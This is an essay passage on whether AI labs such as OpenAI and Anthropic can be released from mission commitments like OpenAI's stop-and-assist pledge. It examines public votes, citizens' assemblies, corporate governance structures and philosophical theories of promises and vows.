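If each person has a claim to a share of AGI's benefits, that claim is like Omar's loan, and no majority can waive it on another person's behalf. The stop-and-assist commitment is more like the loan to Ruth if people hold the claim to it jointly, so a majority has a better case for releasing OpenAI from that commitment.

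The club's members joined under rules that let a majority manage its money, but nobody joined humanity on such terms. A defender can fairly reply that most citizens never chose their state either, and that its majorities still bind them. But a citizen usually knows beforehand how votes work and which of her rights they cannot override, and she may have courts to protect those rights. The rules for a referendum on OpenAI would be written for the occasion, and OpenAI would have a great deal to gain from influencing them. A majority could plausibly release the company from a joint commitment only if a world procedure with settled limits already existed. Until then, a vote in favour would be good evidence that OpenAI was justified in breaking the commitment, but the company would still be breaking it.

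### A proposed ballot in California

The closest thing to a public vote on a lab's mission was a proposed California ballot initiative that would have made the mission harder to abandon. A campaigner filed it in December 2025 to regulate research organisations that began as nonprofits. Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* describes the original version, which applied to organisations with assets above $1 billion and a stated mission of research for the benefit of humanity or the public good. OpenAI fits that description. A new state board could have reversed any conversion to a for-profit company since January 2024.

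*A.G. File No. 2025-032* (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) analyses an amended version that dealt directly with release. A nonprofit would have needed a court's approval to waive its control over the company that received its assets. Any change to the terms of a conversion would have needed the consent of the new board and the state's Department of Justice, and a court's approval.

Californians never voted on the proposed law because its campaign did not collect the 546,651 signatures it needed, according to *Initiative* (Hackeling, 2026), a notice from state election officials dated 14 August. If the law had passed, a later majority could have repealed it, but repeal would have removed only the legal obstacles the law had created and would not have ended a promise OpenAI had made to people outside California.

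### How AI companies have consulted the public

AI companies have often consulted the public, mostly about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding "what rules AI systems should follow". Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The political theorist Landemore, who advised the programme, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never came close to the scale OpenAI could support. Landemore also describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans for principles and used them to refine a model. In some areas, that model was less biased than the standard one.

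Later consultations used a range of methods. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts, and their rankings agreed with the company's rules for its models about 80 per cent of the time. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes the project's Global Dialogues, in which people discussed trade-offs with the help of AI. Anthropic used an AI interviewer for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, and Anthropic (2026) reports a conventional survey by the polling firm YouGov.

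| Consultation | Participants | What happened to the results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic refined a model on them, but consulted no members of the public on Claude's new constitution in January 2026 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals and not others, without checking the final wording with participants |
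| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries | Companies and governments could use them as they wished |
| Anthropic's interviews, December 2025 | About 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Anthropic published users' hopes and fears |
| Anthropic's survey, late 2025 | 51,993 Americans | Anthropic plans to repeat the survey, but did not undertake to follow the answers |

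None of these results bound a lab to do anything, and no organiser seems to have asked whether people would release a lab from its mission. Anthropic came closest by asking survey respondents what should happen to ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest. Respondents could choose three answers, and 47 per cent chose making companies legally liable for harm, 44 per cent putting safety before growth, and 27 per cent slowing development. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. People with these views might well refuse to release a lab from its mission.

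### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, a smaller group, usually chosen by lot, studies a question before deciding it. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. No comparable assembly has yet had authority over an AI lab.

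Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have a more ambitious proposal. According to Democracy Without Borders, they would replace OpenAI's appointed board members with a global citizens' assembly, or add one to the board. This might make OpenAI's decisions much better, but an assembly that sat as OpenAI's board would be part of the company that made the promise, so it could not release the company from it. In the same way, Ruth could not release herself from her promise to drive Omar's mother by letting a wise committee make her decisions.

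A body that spoke for the promisees would have to be independent of the company. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a world assembly independent of both labs and governments. Such an assembly could hear evidence and would not answer to any one country's voters. But a member chosen by lot has no more authority to speak for the farmer in Peru than Bonta has, unless the farmer or some rule that binds him gave her that authority.

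An assembly could still be useful without the power to release a lab from its promise. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, argues that assemblies are good at judging how much risk a society should accept and at reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately, but are badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents. For the stop-and-assist commitment, an assembly might decide in advance how dangerous a race must become before OpenAI has to stop. Experts would judge how close a rival was to AGI, and the assembly could later review what OpenAI did.

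### What voters would need to know

For a public vote to release a lab from its promise, voters would need to understand what they were giving up, just as a patient has not given informed consent to an operation if her surgeon hid a serious risk. The public and the people who build AI expect very different things from it. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put largely the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. Ninety-one per cent of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

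The employees may be wrong. They see more of the technology, but people who expected less from it may have chosen to work elsewhere. The difference in expectations still matters, because a voter who thinks AI will be a slightly better search engine in 2030 and a lab that expects it to replace most office work would have different bargains in mind.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. So if the public came to share the employees' forecasts, many voters might see more to fear in releasing the lab, though also more to gain. A lab that wanted valid consent would have to publish its internal forecasts and safety tests well before the vote, so that others could challenge them.

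It would also matter who asked the question. Landemore suggests starting a global consultation on the labs' own chatbots, because nothing else reaches so many people so quickly. That may be a sensible way to collect hopes and fears, but for a release, it would mean that OpenAI used its own product to ask people to excuse it. Landemore acknowledges that the models are not neutral, citing an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the answers of 25 models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in a survey of 88 countries.

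### What people would agree to

A lab might argue that it doesn't need a vote because people would release it if they were well informed and thought carefully. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient who would surely want to live.

The standard objection is that hypothetical consent is not consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly said that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Even if Omar would gladly sell Ruth his old bicycle for £50, she may not take it from his shed and leave the money. Likewise, if a lab has made Omar a promise, he has to actually release the lab from it, and the fact that he would have done so is not enough.

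If everyone would want OpenAI to drop a commitment that had become dangerous, that would still help to justify breaking it. But a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient has a further excuse, because she cannot wait for the patient to wake up. Humanity as a whole cannot answer, but OpenAI can hardly say it has no way to ask anyone, since most adults could answer and more than a billion people use ChatGPT.

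It is also unclear what people would agree to, because that depends on what we imagine them believing. They might answer differently if they shared the forecasts of Anthropic's employees than if they kept their own. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. A lab that claims the hypothetical consent of these people has to explain why better information would lead them to agree with it.

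AI may make such claims more tempting. The Collective Intelligence Project tests whether "digital twins", models that stand in for the views of particular groups of people, distort what those groups think. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a critique of simulations that replace real participation. Suppose that a lab could one day consult an accurate twin of each of the world's eight billion people over a weekend. It would learn how people were likely to answer, but they would not yet have released it from its promise. Similarly, if Ruth correctly predicted that Omar would excuse her from Friday's drive, she would have a good reason to ring him, but she would still owe him the trip until he excused her.

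## Amendment and override clauses in the labs' own governance

A lab that cannot get a release from humanity might hope to give itself one. Thomas Hobbes explained the problem with this in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that a ruler who can repeal the laws is not subject to them, because whoever can bind can also release, and so "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Likewise, a promise does not bind someone who can cancel it at will. If Ruth tells Omar, "I'll drive your mother to the hospital unless I change my mind," he learns her plans but gains no claim on her.

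Companies need to revise their rules as circumstances change, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have ways to do so. Some of these are override clauses, which let named people change or remove a mission or the body that guards it. Such a clause can be a fair condition of a promise or a way for the promisor to release itself from it.

### Promises that their makers may cancel

Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if it leaves the promisor free to do as she likes. A factory that agrees to buy as much coal as it chooses to order has promised nothing, because it could order none and still keep the agreement. If it instead agrees to buy all the coal it needs from one merchant, it has made a real promise, even if nobody knows how much it will need, because it has given up buying from anyone else.

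Two Texas cases show when a power to change the terms makes a promise illusory. Blockbuster, a film-rental company, required its online customers to take disputes to private arbitration but reserved the right to change its terms at any time. In 2009 a federal judge refused to enforce the arbitration clause because Blockbuster could have rewritten it even for disputes that had already arisen. The Texas Supreme Court had enforced a similar scheme in 2002 against an employee of Halliburton, an oil services company. Halliburton could end its scheme only after ten days' notice, and it could not change the rules for a dispute it already knew about.

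Courts refuse to enforce illusory promises mainly because each side of a contract must give something for what it gets. A moral promise needs nothing in return, but notice and limits still affect what the promisor owes. Suppose Ruth promises to drive Omar's mother every Friday and tells him that she may stop if she gives two weeks' notice. He can't complain when she gives notice, but until then she always owes him at least the next two drives. If she had mentioned the notice period only when she wanted to stop, she would have been adding a condition to a promise she had already made. If she had told him at the start that she might stop at any time, she would have been honest but would have owed him nothing.

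How much a promise binds also depends on who can end it. Ruth binds herself more if Omar's sister can call off the drives than if Ruth's husband can, since he would like her home on Fridays. Similarly, a commitment hardly constrains a lab if the lab's own managers can cancel it, but it does if only an independent body can.

OpenAI did not reserve the power to amend its Charter, so it could not defend a change by saying it had warned everyone that it might make one. By contrast, Delaware law lets every company amend its certificate of incorporation, including Anthropic and the company behind OpenAI's business.

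### Benefit corporations and the people they should benefit

Both companies are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose.

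Delaware's statute gives directors wide freedom in striking this balance. Under section 365, they satisfy their duties if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and choose something that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Suppose a new model would earn a lab $5 billion but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident. A board that studied the safety tests could probably launch the model or hold it back without breaching its duties. If it had refused to look at the tests, it would have trouble showing that it was well informed.

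The same section provides that directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Legally, the farmer in Peru is therefore in the position of Hart's aged mother. Anthropic's directors must take the benefit of humanity into account, but they do not owe it to him to do so. OpenAI's position is more awkward, because its directors do not legally have the fiduciary duty to humanity that OpenAI professes in its Charter. OpenAI may still have a moral duty to humanity, but adopting this legal form did not give humanity a claim.

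Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Section 367 requires them to own together at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. At that price, about 22,500 shares would be enough. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, roughly OpenAI's value when it restructured, the stockholders would need to own $10 billion worth. They could also sue on the ground that the directors had given humanity too much weight and investors too little.

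A benefit corporation can also drop its purpose. Until 2020, Delaware required holders of two-thirds of the outstanding shares entitled to vote to approve this. The legislature then removed that rule, so now the board must propose the change and a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it, as with most changes to a company's certificate. A company can still require a higher threshold.

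By Hobbes's standard, a purpose that the company's own directors and stockholders can delete does not bind the company for long. A defender can answer that the law is public, so anyone who reads the purpose clause can learn that it is revocable. That seems right, and it makes the clause something like Ruth's promise with a notice period, since the directors must keep weighing the public benefit until the company openly amends its certificate. But the clause supports only a modest promise, to pursue the mission for as long as the company keeps it. A lab that tells the public it will serve humanity without mentioning this condition invites people to expect more.

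### OpenAI's special shares

OpenAI put its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of its mission. The Foundation's Class N shares give it power over the company's directors, and the company cannot change the mission without the Foundation's consent. On paper this is a good answer to Hobbes, because the company cannot release itself from the mission on its own.

But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens that answer. Suppose the nine decide, as directors of the company, that part of its mission has become a burden, and ask the Foundation to agree to a change. If the Foundation's board decides by a simple majority, six votes are enough, so the nine can approve their own request even if both other directors object.

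OpenAI could reply that the nine directors who sit on both boards have different duties on each. As directors of a charity, they must put its purpose first, and an attorney general can take them to court if they don't. Many people hold two offices honestly. But the arrangement relies on each director to reject, when acting for the Foundation, an argument that persuaded them when acting for the company, and the public will rarely be able to tell whether they tried. Adding directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would help, but they would need to be a majority to make its consent clearly independent.

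OpenAI and the two attorneys general could also change the Foundation's powers by rewriting their October 2025 agreements. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI asked for changes should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. The pressure would then come from investors who would pay more for a company with fewer obligations.

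### Anthropic's trust before the company went public

In 2023, Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect some of the company's directors, and the number it could elect grew in stages. The trust holds this power through Class T, a class of shares created for it alone. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, whom the company tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success.

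The trust's right to choose most of Anthropic's directors protects the mission only if the trustees use it. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the latest appointment, as the business ethicist Kingston noted in a forum comment. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that a director resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in October. The trust's appointees then held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could ordinarily break a tie.

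Anthropic's stockholders could also override the trust. A large enough majority could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry in an online database, records that until November 2025 this took 75 per cent of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and some non-voting ones. The alternative was to win majorities of the founders' shares and the preferred shares, which investors mostly hold. According to Longterm Wiki, the 75 per cent threshold then rose to 85 per cent, and the alternative began with the approval of 75 per cent of the founders' voting common stock.

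The higher threshold made the trust harder to remove by the first route, since anyone with just over 15 per cent of the votes could block a change, up from just over 25 per cent before. Anthropic said the threshold rose with the trust's power because the company would need to experiment less as it gained experience, and because more would be at stake.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, was unconvinced.

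The post complains that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate the Trust", and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Calling the trust "powerless" seems too strong, because removing it would take 85 per cent of the votes or a group that included most of the founders. The complaint about secrecy is fairer, because Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust.

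By October 2026 the override was even harder to find. loops read the company's latest certificate and found no provision that let other stockholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent and large majorities of other classes. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must lie in the unpublished trust agreement. People who heard Anthropic praise the trust therefore could not find out how it could be abolished. Anthropic could hardly claim that they had accepted the override as a condition of its promise.

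### Who holds the votes at Anthropic now

Anthropic rearranged these powers before its shares began trading in November 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its founders. Anthropic now has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
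|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9 per cent of general votes, between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

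(Anthropic's Class N shares have nothing to do with OpenAI's, which carry control of the board.)

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can fill those seats by themselves. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

The founders can use their majority only if most of them agree on how to vote the Class F share; otherwise, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

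Under Delaware's general rules, neither Anthropic's founders nor its investors can delete the company's public purpose alone. The founders could outvote all the Class A shares by 50.1 per cent to 49.9, which is enough to block or pass an ordinary amendment. But the board must propose the amendment first, and the trust chooses most of the board. Delaware also gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, so the trust could normally block an attempt to take away its power to elect directors.

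Anthropic seems to have made an exception to these rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Other reports on the employees' shares fit this. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the shares in September as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says they vote on "specified protections". Most likely, the founders and employees can now change or remove the trust if they agree. It is unconfirmed how large a majority of employees this takes and whether other shareholders must also approve.

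If that reading is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors towards people inside the company. This has some advantages. Employees know more than almost anyone about how Anthropic builds its models, and many joined because of its mission. Like Priya, the researcher who gave up a better-paid job, they may have their own claims to have the company keep to that mission. They could refuse to go along with founders who had lost interest in safety.

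They also have much to gain from the company's success. The employees' special shares pay nothing, but staff at AI companies usually own ordinary shares too, and the founders employ them. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at November's price. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would still leave them more than $4 billion. If the founders and employees removed the trust, Anthropic would come close to releasing itself from its own promise, and Hobbes thought that a promise does not bind someone who can release himself from it.

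Anthropic has also planned for a future without the trust's share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the company's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace most of the directors at a single election. These are useful delays, but the company can amend the certificate that contains the public benefit provisions.

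### The case for a kill switch

Fried and a co-author, Reiter, argue that investors should be able to remove the body that guards a company's mission. In a paper that Fortune described in June, before Anthropic went public, they judge Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, a power Fortune calls a "kill switch". They think Anthropic has not resolved the tension between its mission and its investors' interests, but has given investors a way to end the arrangement if it fails.

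A guardian that nobody can remove is dangerous. Trustees who choose their own successors might become careless or adopt eccentric ideas about what benefits humanity, and nobody could correct them. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the company's shares, leaving less money for the mission. Investors also have a strong reason to watch the guardian closely, since they lose money when it makes mistakes. If removal takes a very large majority, they will probably manage it only when the guardian has lost almost everyone's confidence.

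Without an override clause, an owner and an independent board can spend years fighting over who has the final say, as happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the company's social mission, while Unilever controlled its finances. The independent directors chose their own successors, and neither side could dismiss the other. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever responded the next year by selling the business in Israel to a local company, which continued the sales, and the independent board sued. The two sides settled but were in court again in 2024, when the board accused Unilever of stopping it from speaking about Gaza.

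A kill switch would have ended that fight quickly, but it would also have made Unilever's promise nearly worthless. Ben & Jerry's wanted an independent board so that the board could take positions its owner disliked. If Unilever had been able to abolish the board in 2021, the board could have protected the mission only as long as Unilever didn't object. An AI lab would have the same problem on a much larger scale, because the guardian of its mission matters most when safety is expensive.

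Critics of the kill switch object mainly that investors control it, because investors have a conflict of interest. An activist investor might buy enough shares to reach the threshold together with like-minded owners, replace the trust's directors with people who would drop a costly commitment, and sell once the share price had risen. Anthropic's founders can now prevent this as long as they hold their special share, but at a company without such a share, the threshold would be the only protection.

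A high voting threshold gives less protection than it appears to. If 85 per cent of a randomly chosen group of citizens agreed that a guardian had failed, that would be impressive evidence, because their interests and opinions would vary. Investors might reach the same percentage just because they all wanted a higher share price. Requiring separate majorities of investors, employees and an independent body would provide better evidence, since what tempts one group may not tempt the others.

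Removing a guardian also doesn't have to end the duty it guards. When a trustee steals from a family trust, a court can dismiss the trustee and appoint another, and the children keep their claims. Fried and Reiter worry about a guardian that nobody can remove. That is a good reason to let someone replace Anthropic's trustees but a much weaker reason to let investors abolish the trust, and it gives investors no authority to release Anthropic from what it owes other people.

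### Anthropic's withdrawn pause commitment

Anthropic has already withdrawn one important pledge. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set rules for deciding when its models had become too dangerous to develop without stronger protections. Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell short of what those models required. This was its nearest equivalent to OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment, although it depended on Anthropic's own readiness rather than a rival's progress. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did.

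Anthropic publicly argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It said it would also lose its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence how others used them. It had hoped its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, but in its view they had not done enough to make a lone pause worthwhile. It replaced the old commitment with a promise of more public reporting about risks, and set out separately what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do.

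Anthropic said from the start that it might change the policy. The 2023 version let the board approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent it did not need, and placed no limit on what the board could change. The company promised to publish changes before they took effect. The policy also included a narrow exception for emergencies, in which the company might loosen its restrictions, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe by developing AI recklessly.

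On a strict reading, Anthropic promised to pause only while its board kept the policy, so it broke no promise by changing the policy. That makes the pledge much weaker than it sounded. People who heard that Anthropic would stop if its safety measures fell behind would naturally have expected it to do so even if stopping hurt the company.

A less strict reading seems more plausible. People usually understand a power to amend a policy as a power to improve it, for example by correcting a badly designed test or raising a standard. An employer that may revise the staff handbook can change the holiday rules, but staff would rightly object if it used that power to abolish their pay. If the pause was the central commitment of the 2023 policy, a researcher who joined Anthropic because of that commitment could reasonably have expected the board to revise the details but keep the pause.

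On this reading, Anthropic's reasons do not show that anyone released it from its promise, but they might justify breaking it. If a lone pause really would have made people less safe, Anthropic may have been right to withdraw the commitment, and it has already explained itself to the people who relied on it. But competition is an awkward excuse, because rivals were already racing in 2023, and their progress is the main drawback of pausing. A company that intends to pause only if others do can say so at the start. Every lab can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will pause, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did.

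Anthropic still takes this view. According to Mowshowitz, its October filing indicates that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will not adopt other measures to slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. OpenAI could use the same reasoning to withdraw its commitment to stop competing with a careful rival. But it would find it harder to present the withdrawal as an amendment, because it never told anyone that its board could amend the Charter.

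## Promises that nobody can release

If humanity cannot release OpenAI from the stop-and-assist commitment, and no official, electorate or board can do so on its behalf, then nobody can. OpenAI might then have made no promise at all, something more like a vow, or a promise that will continue to bind it. People face a smaller version of this problem when someone they made a promise to dies or can no longer be reached.

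### Promises to the dead and the unreachable

Ruth promises her dying uncle that she will keep his apple orchard, so that the village children can go on picking the fruit. Twenty years later the last children have moved away, and a hospice wants to buy the land. Her uncle would probably tell her to sell, but she cannot ask him.

In *Methods of Ethics*, a Victorian study of common moral beliefs, Sidgwick discusses promises like this one. He notes that people ordinarily think we should keep our promises to the dead, even though nothing can injure them any more. This becomes difficult when circumstances change, because keeping the promise may then be the opposite of what both sides would have wanted.

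Sidgwick points out that the intention of Ruth's uncle could mean either what he understood by "keep the orchard" or the result he hoped for, which was fruit for the children. Normally a promisor owes only the act she promised, so Ruth would still have to keep the orchard if she merely came to think that apples were bad for children's teeth. But when circumstances have changed a great deal and nobody can revise the promise, Sidgwick thinks most people would let her consider what her uncle would have wanted. That makes her duty vague, since it is hard to know what someone would have wanted in a situation he never imagined. Some people would therefore hold her to the exact words, and others would say that her duty has ended.

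OpenAI has less to guess at than Ruth does, because it explained in the Charter that it made the stop-and-assist commitment so that there would be enough time for safety precautions.

Ott argues in *Are There Duties To The Dead?* that we owe the dead nothing. In one example, Mrs White spends much of her working life on a small laundromat and leaves it to her son Jimmy. Ott argues that Jimmy cannot have a duty to her to keep it going, because she no longer exists. Even if Ott is right, this does not help OpenAI, because humanity exists and so is more like a promisee who is out of reach than one who has died.

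In law, there is usually someone who can release a promise. Wharton explains in *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts* that when one of two joint promisees dies, the other can still sue, and that when the second dies, the right passes to that person's representatives. Humanity has no such representative to take over its claim.

### Whether the promise is void

Many philosophers hold that only the promisee can release a promisor. *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* (Molina 2023) traces this view from Grotius and Kant to Hart and Owens. If the power to release is part of what a promise is, a promise to a party that can never use that power may be void. A strict will theorist would say this about OpenAI's promise to humanity. Ruth's promise to her uncle is not a counterexample, because he could have released her while he was alive.

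A lighthouse keeper's promise is a better example. He announces by radio that the light will burn all night. Nearby ships can receive his message but cannot transmit, so nobody can release him before morning. If he goes to bed at midnight and a ship that was steering by the light runs aground, the crew can fairly say that he broke his word to them. They wanted to know what he would do and didn't need authority over him.

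A will theorist could reply that the crew have the power to release the keeper and only lack a transmitter. Humanity also has no way of deciding what message to send. But the crew's complaint doesn't seem to depend on that power. They would have the same complaint if they had been asleep and unable to decide anything, as long as their captain had heard the broadcast and set the course by it. So a promise does not seem to be void just because nobody can use the power to release the promisor. It matters more that somebody on the ship heard the keeper, whereas most people have never heard of OpenAI's Charter.

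Molina thinks either side can end some duties owed to another person, and calls these arrangements commitments. When Paula agrees to be faithful to her partner John, she owes him fidelity, and he may blame her if she cheats. But she can end the duty by telling him that it is over. If OpenAI meant "we commit" in this sense, it could release itself by announcing that it had changed its mind. It would then owe people an explanation if it had no good reason, but not an apology for breaking its word.

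This model suits relationships that are valuable only while both people want them, but not the stop-and-assist commitment, which is supposed to restrain OpenAI late in a race, when the company would most want to cancel it. Molina accepts that some duties, such as the duty not to injure people, work only if the person who has them cannot cancel them. A promise to stop racing seems to create a duty of this kind.

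### Whether it is a vow

Perhaps OpenAI has bound itself without owing anything to anyone in particular. Thomas Aquinas defined a vow as a promise to God, but many modern vows have no recipient at all. Liberman's *On the Rationality of Vow-Making* gives the example of the Hippocratic Oath. A new doctor has no patients yet, and her future patients cannot accept the oath, which binds her whether or not they want it to.

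Liberman understands a vow as a resolution that allows no excuses, and thinks breaking one is a different kind of failure from breaking a promise. Suppose Alma and her friend Bart promise each other not to leave graduate school before their exams. If Alma leaves, she wrongs Bart. If she had made only a private vow to stay, people might call her weak-willed, but she would have wronged nobody. Other philosophers think vows also have moral force. In *Promising's Neglected Siblings*, Kyle Fruh argues that a theory of promising should also explain oaths and vows, and doubts that Scanlon's theory can.

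Treating the Charter as a vow has a clear advantage, because nobody needs to have heard a vow or accepted it. It also explains why nobody can release OpenAI. (Religious vows are easier to escape. The Catholic Church lets certain officials dispense believers from them, but believers accept that those officials may act for God, and nobody has that standing for humanity.)

The disadvantage of treating the Charter as only a vow shows after a breach. Suppose OpenAI keeps racing against a careful rival in 2030 and, by luck, nobody is hurt. On this view, OpenAI has broken its vow but has no one to apologise to. That seems wrong in the case of Priya, the researcher who turned down twice the salary because she believed a lab's promise. It also fits badly with OpenAI's statement that its duty is "to humanity".

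The Charter may be both a vow and a promise. Liberman notes that people can make a vow and a promise with the same words, as couples do when they marry. OpenAI's words could then be a promise to Priya and others who knew about them and took them seriously, and a vow with respect to the farmer in Peru. On this reading, OpenAI offers less than it appears to in the Charter, but there is no need to explain how someone can receive a promise they have never heard of.

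### Whether it binds harder

If OpenAI did make a promise to everyone, the fact that nobody can release it from that promise makes the promise last longer than others, but not weightier. Suppose Ruth promised her uncle, who has since died, that she would water his roses on Friday, and promised Omar that she would drive his mother to the hospital at the same hour. She should drive, even though Omar could release her and her uncle no longer can.

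Breaking a promise may even be easier to justify when nobody can release the promisor than when a living promisee refuses to. Sidgwick thinks that if circumstances change enough, nearly everyone would agree that the promisee ought to release the promisor. A living promisee's refusal may be a sign that the promisor has missed something, but she can't infer that from a dead promisee's silence. She then has to judge her own case, which is dangerous. Ruth would gain a lot of money by selling the orchard, so she should at least ask someone who knew her uncle and would gain nothing from the sale. A lab with billions of dollars at stake has much more reason to let outsiders check its reasoning.

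### Ways out without a release

OpenAI can fulfil the stop-and-assist commitment by no longer competing with the other project and helping it until it succeeds. OpenAI would not have to count this as a defeat. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The duty would end early if the rival stopped qualifying, for example because a reckless buyer took it over.

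Impossibility is a narrower excuse. The rival might refuse OpenAI's help, which would excuse OpenAI from assisting but not from stopping. Stopping is hard to call impossible, because according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work in 2026 when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability. Liberman excuses a person who cannot keep a vow only if the impossibility is not her own fault. If Ruth sells her car on Thursday, she can't excuse herself on Friday by saying she has no car. A lab might likewise say that a long pause would bankrupt it because it owes so much for computers and buildings, but a lab that promised to stop in certain conditions should avoid contracts that would ruin it if it did.

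A promise can also lose its point when circumstances change. Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that a promise turns a reason to do something for the promisee's sake into a duty. If that reason disappears, the duty loses the main source of its content. Suppose governments set a common speed limit for AI development and put inspectors in every lab. OpenAI and its rival could then compete without cutting short anyone's safety work, and the commitment to stop competing would have lost its point.

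OpenAI might argue that something like this has already happened, because it now thinks, as it wrote in November 2026, that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". That is a reason to worry about giving one rival all of its technology. But OpenAI could address that worry by helping only with safety research, and it would still have to stop racing. OpenAI already knew about the danger of concentrated power when it made the commitment, because it promised in the same Charter not to contribute to that danger.

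The remaining way out of such a promise is to break it with justification. Sidgwick imagines someone who has promised to give a person something and comes to believe it would poison them. Nobody thinks he should hand it over, even if the promisee insists that it is wholesome food. Sidgwick could not find a clear line between this case and milder ones, in which the promisor should defer to the promisee's judgement.

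Philosophers disagree about what a promisor owes after a justified breach. W. D. Ross thought that someone who misses an appointment to help accident victims should still make it up to the friend left waiting. Owens considers someone who suffers a moderately serious injury just before going on holiday with a friend. Owens thinks that if the injury justifies staying at home, the promise no longer binds and the friend has not been wronged. Even so, most of us would ring the friend and offer to pay for the unused ticket.

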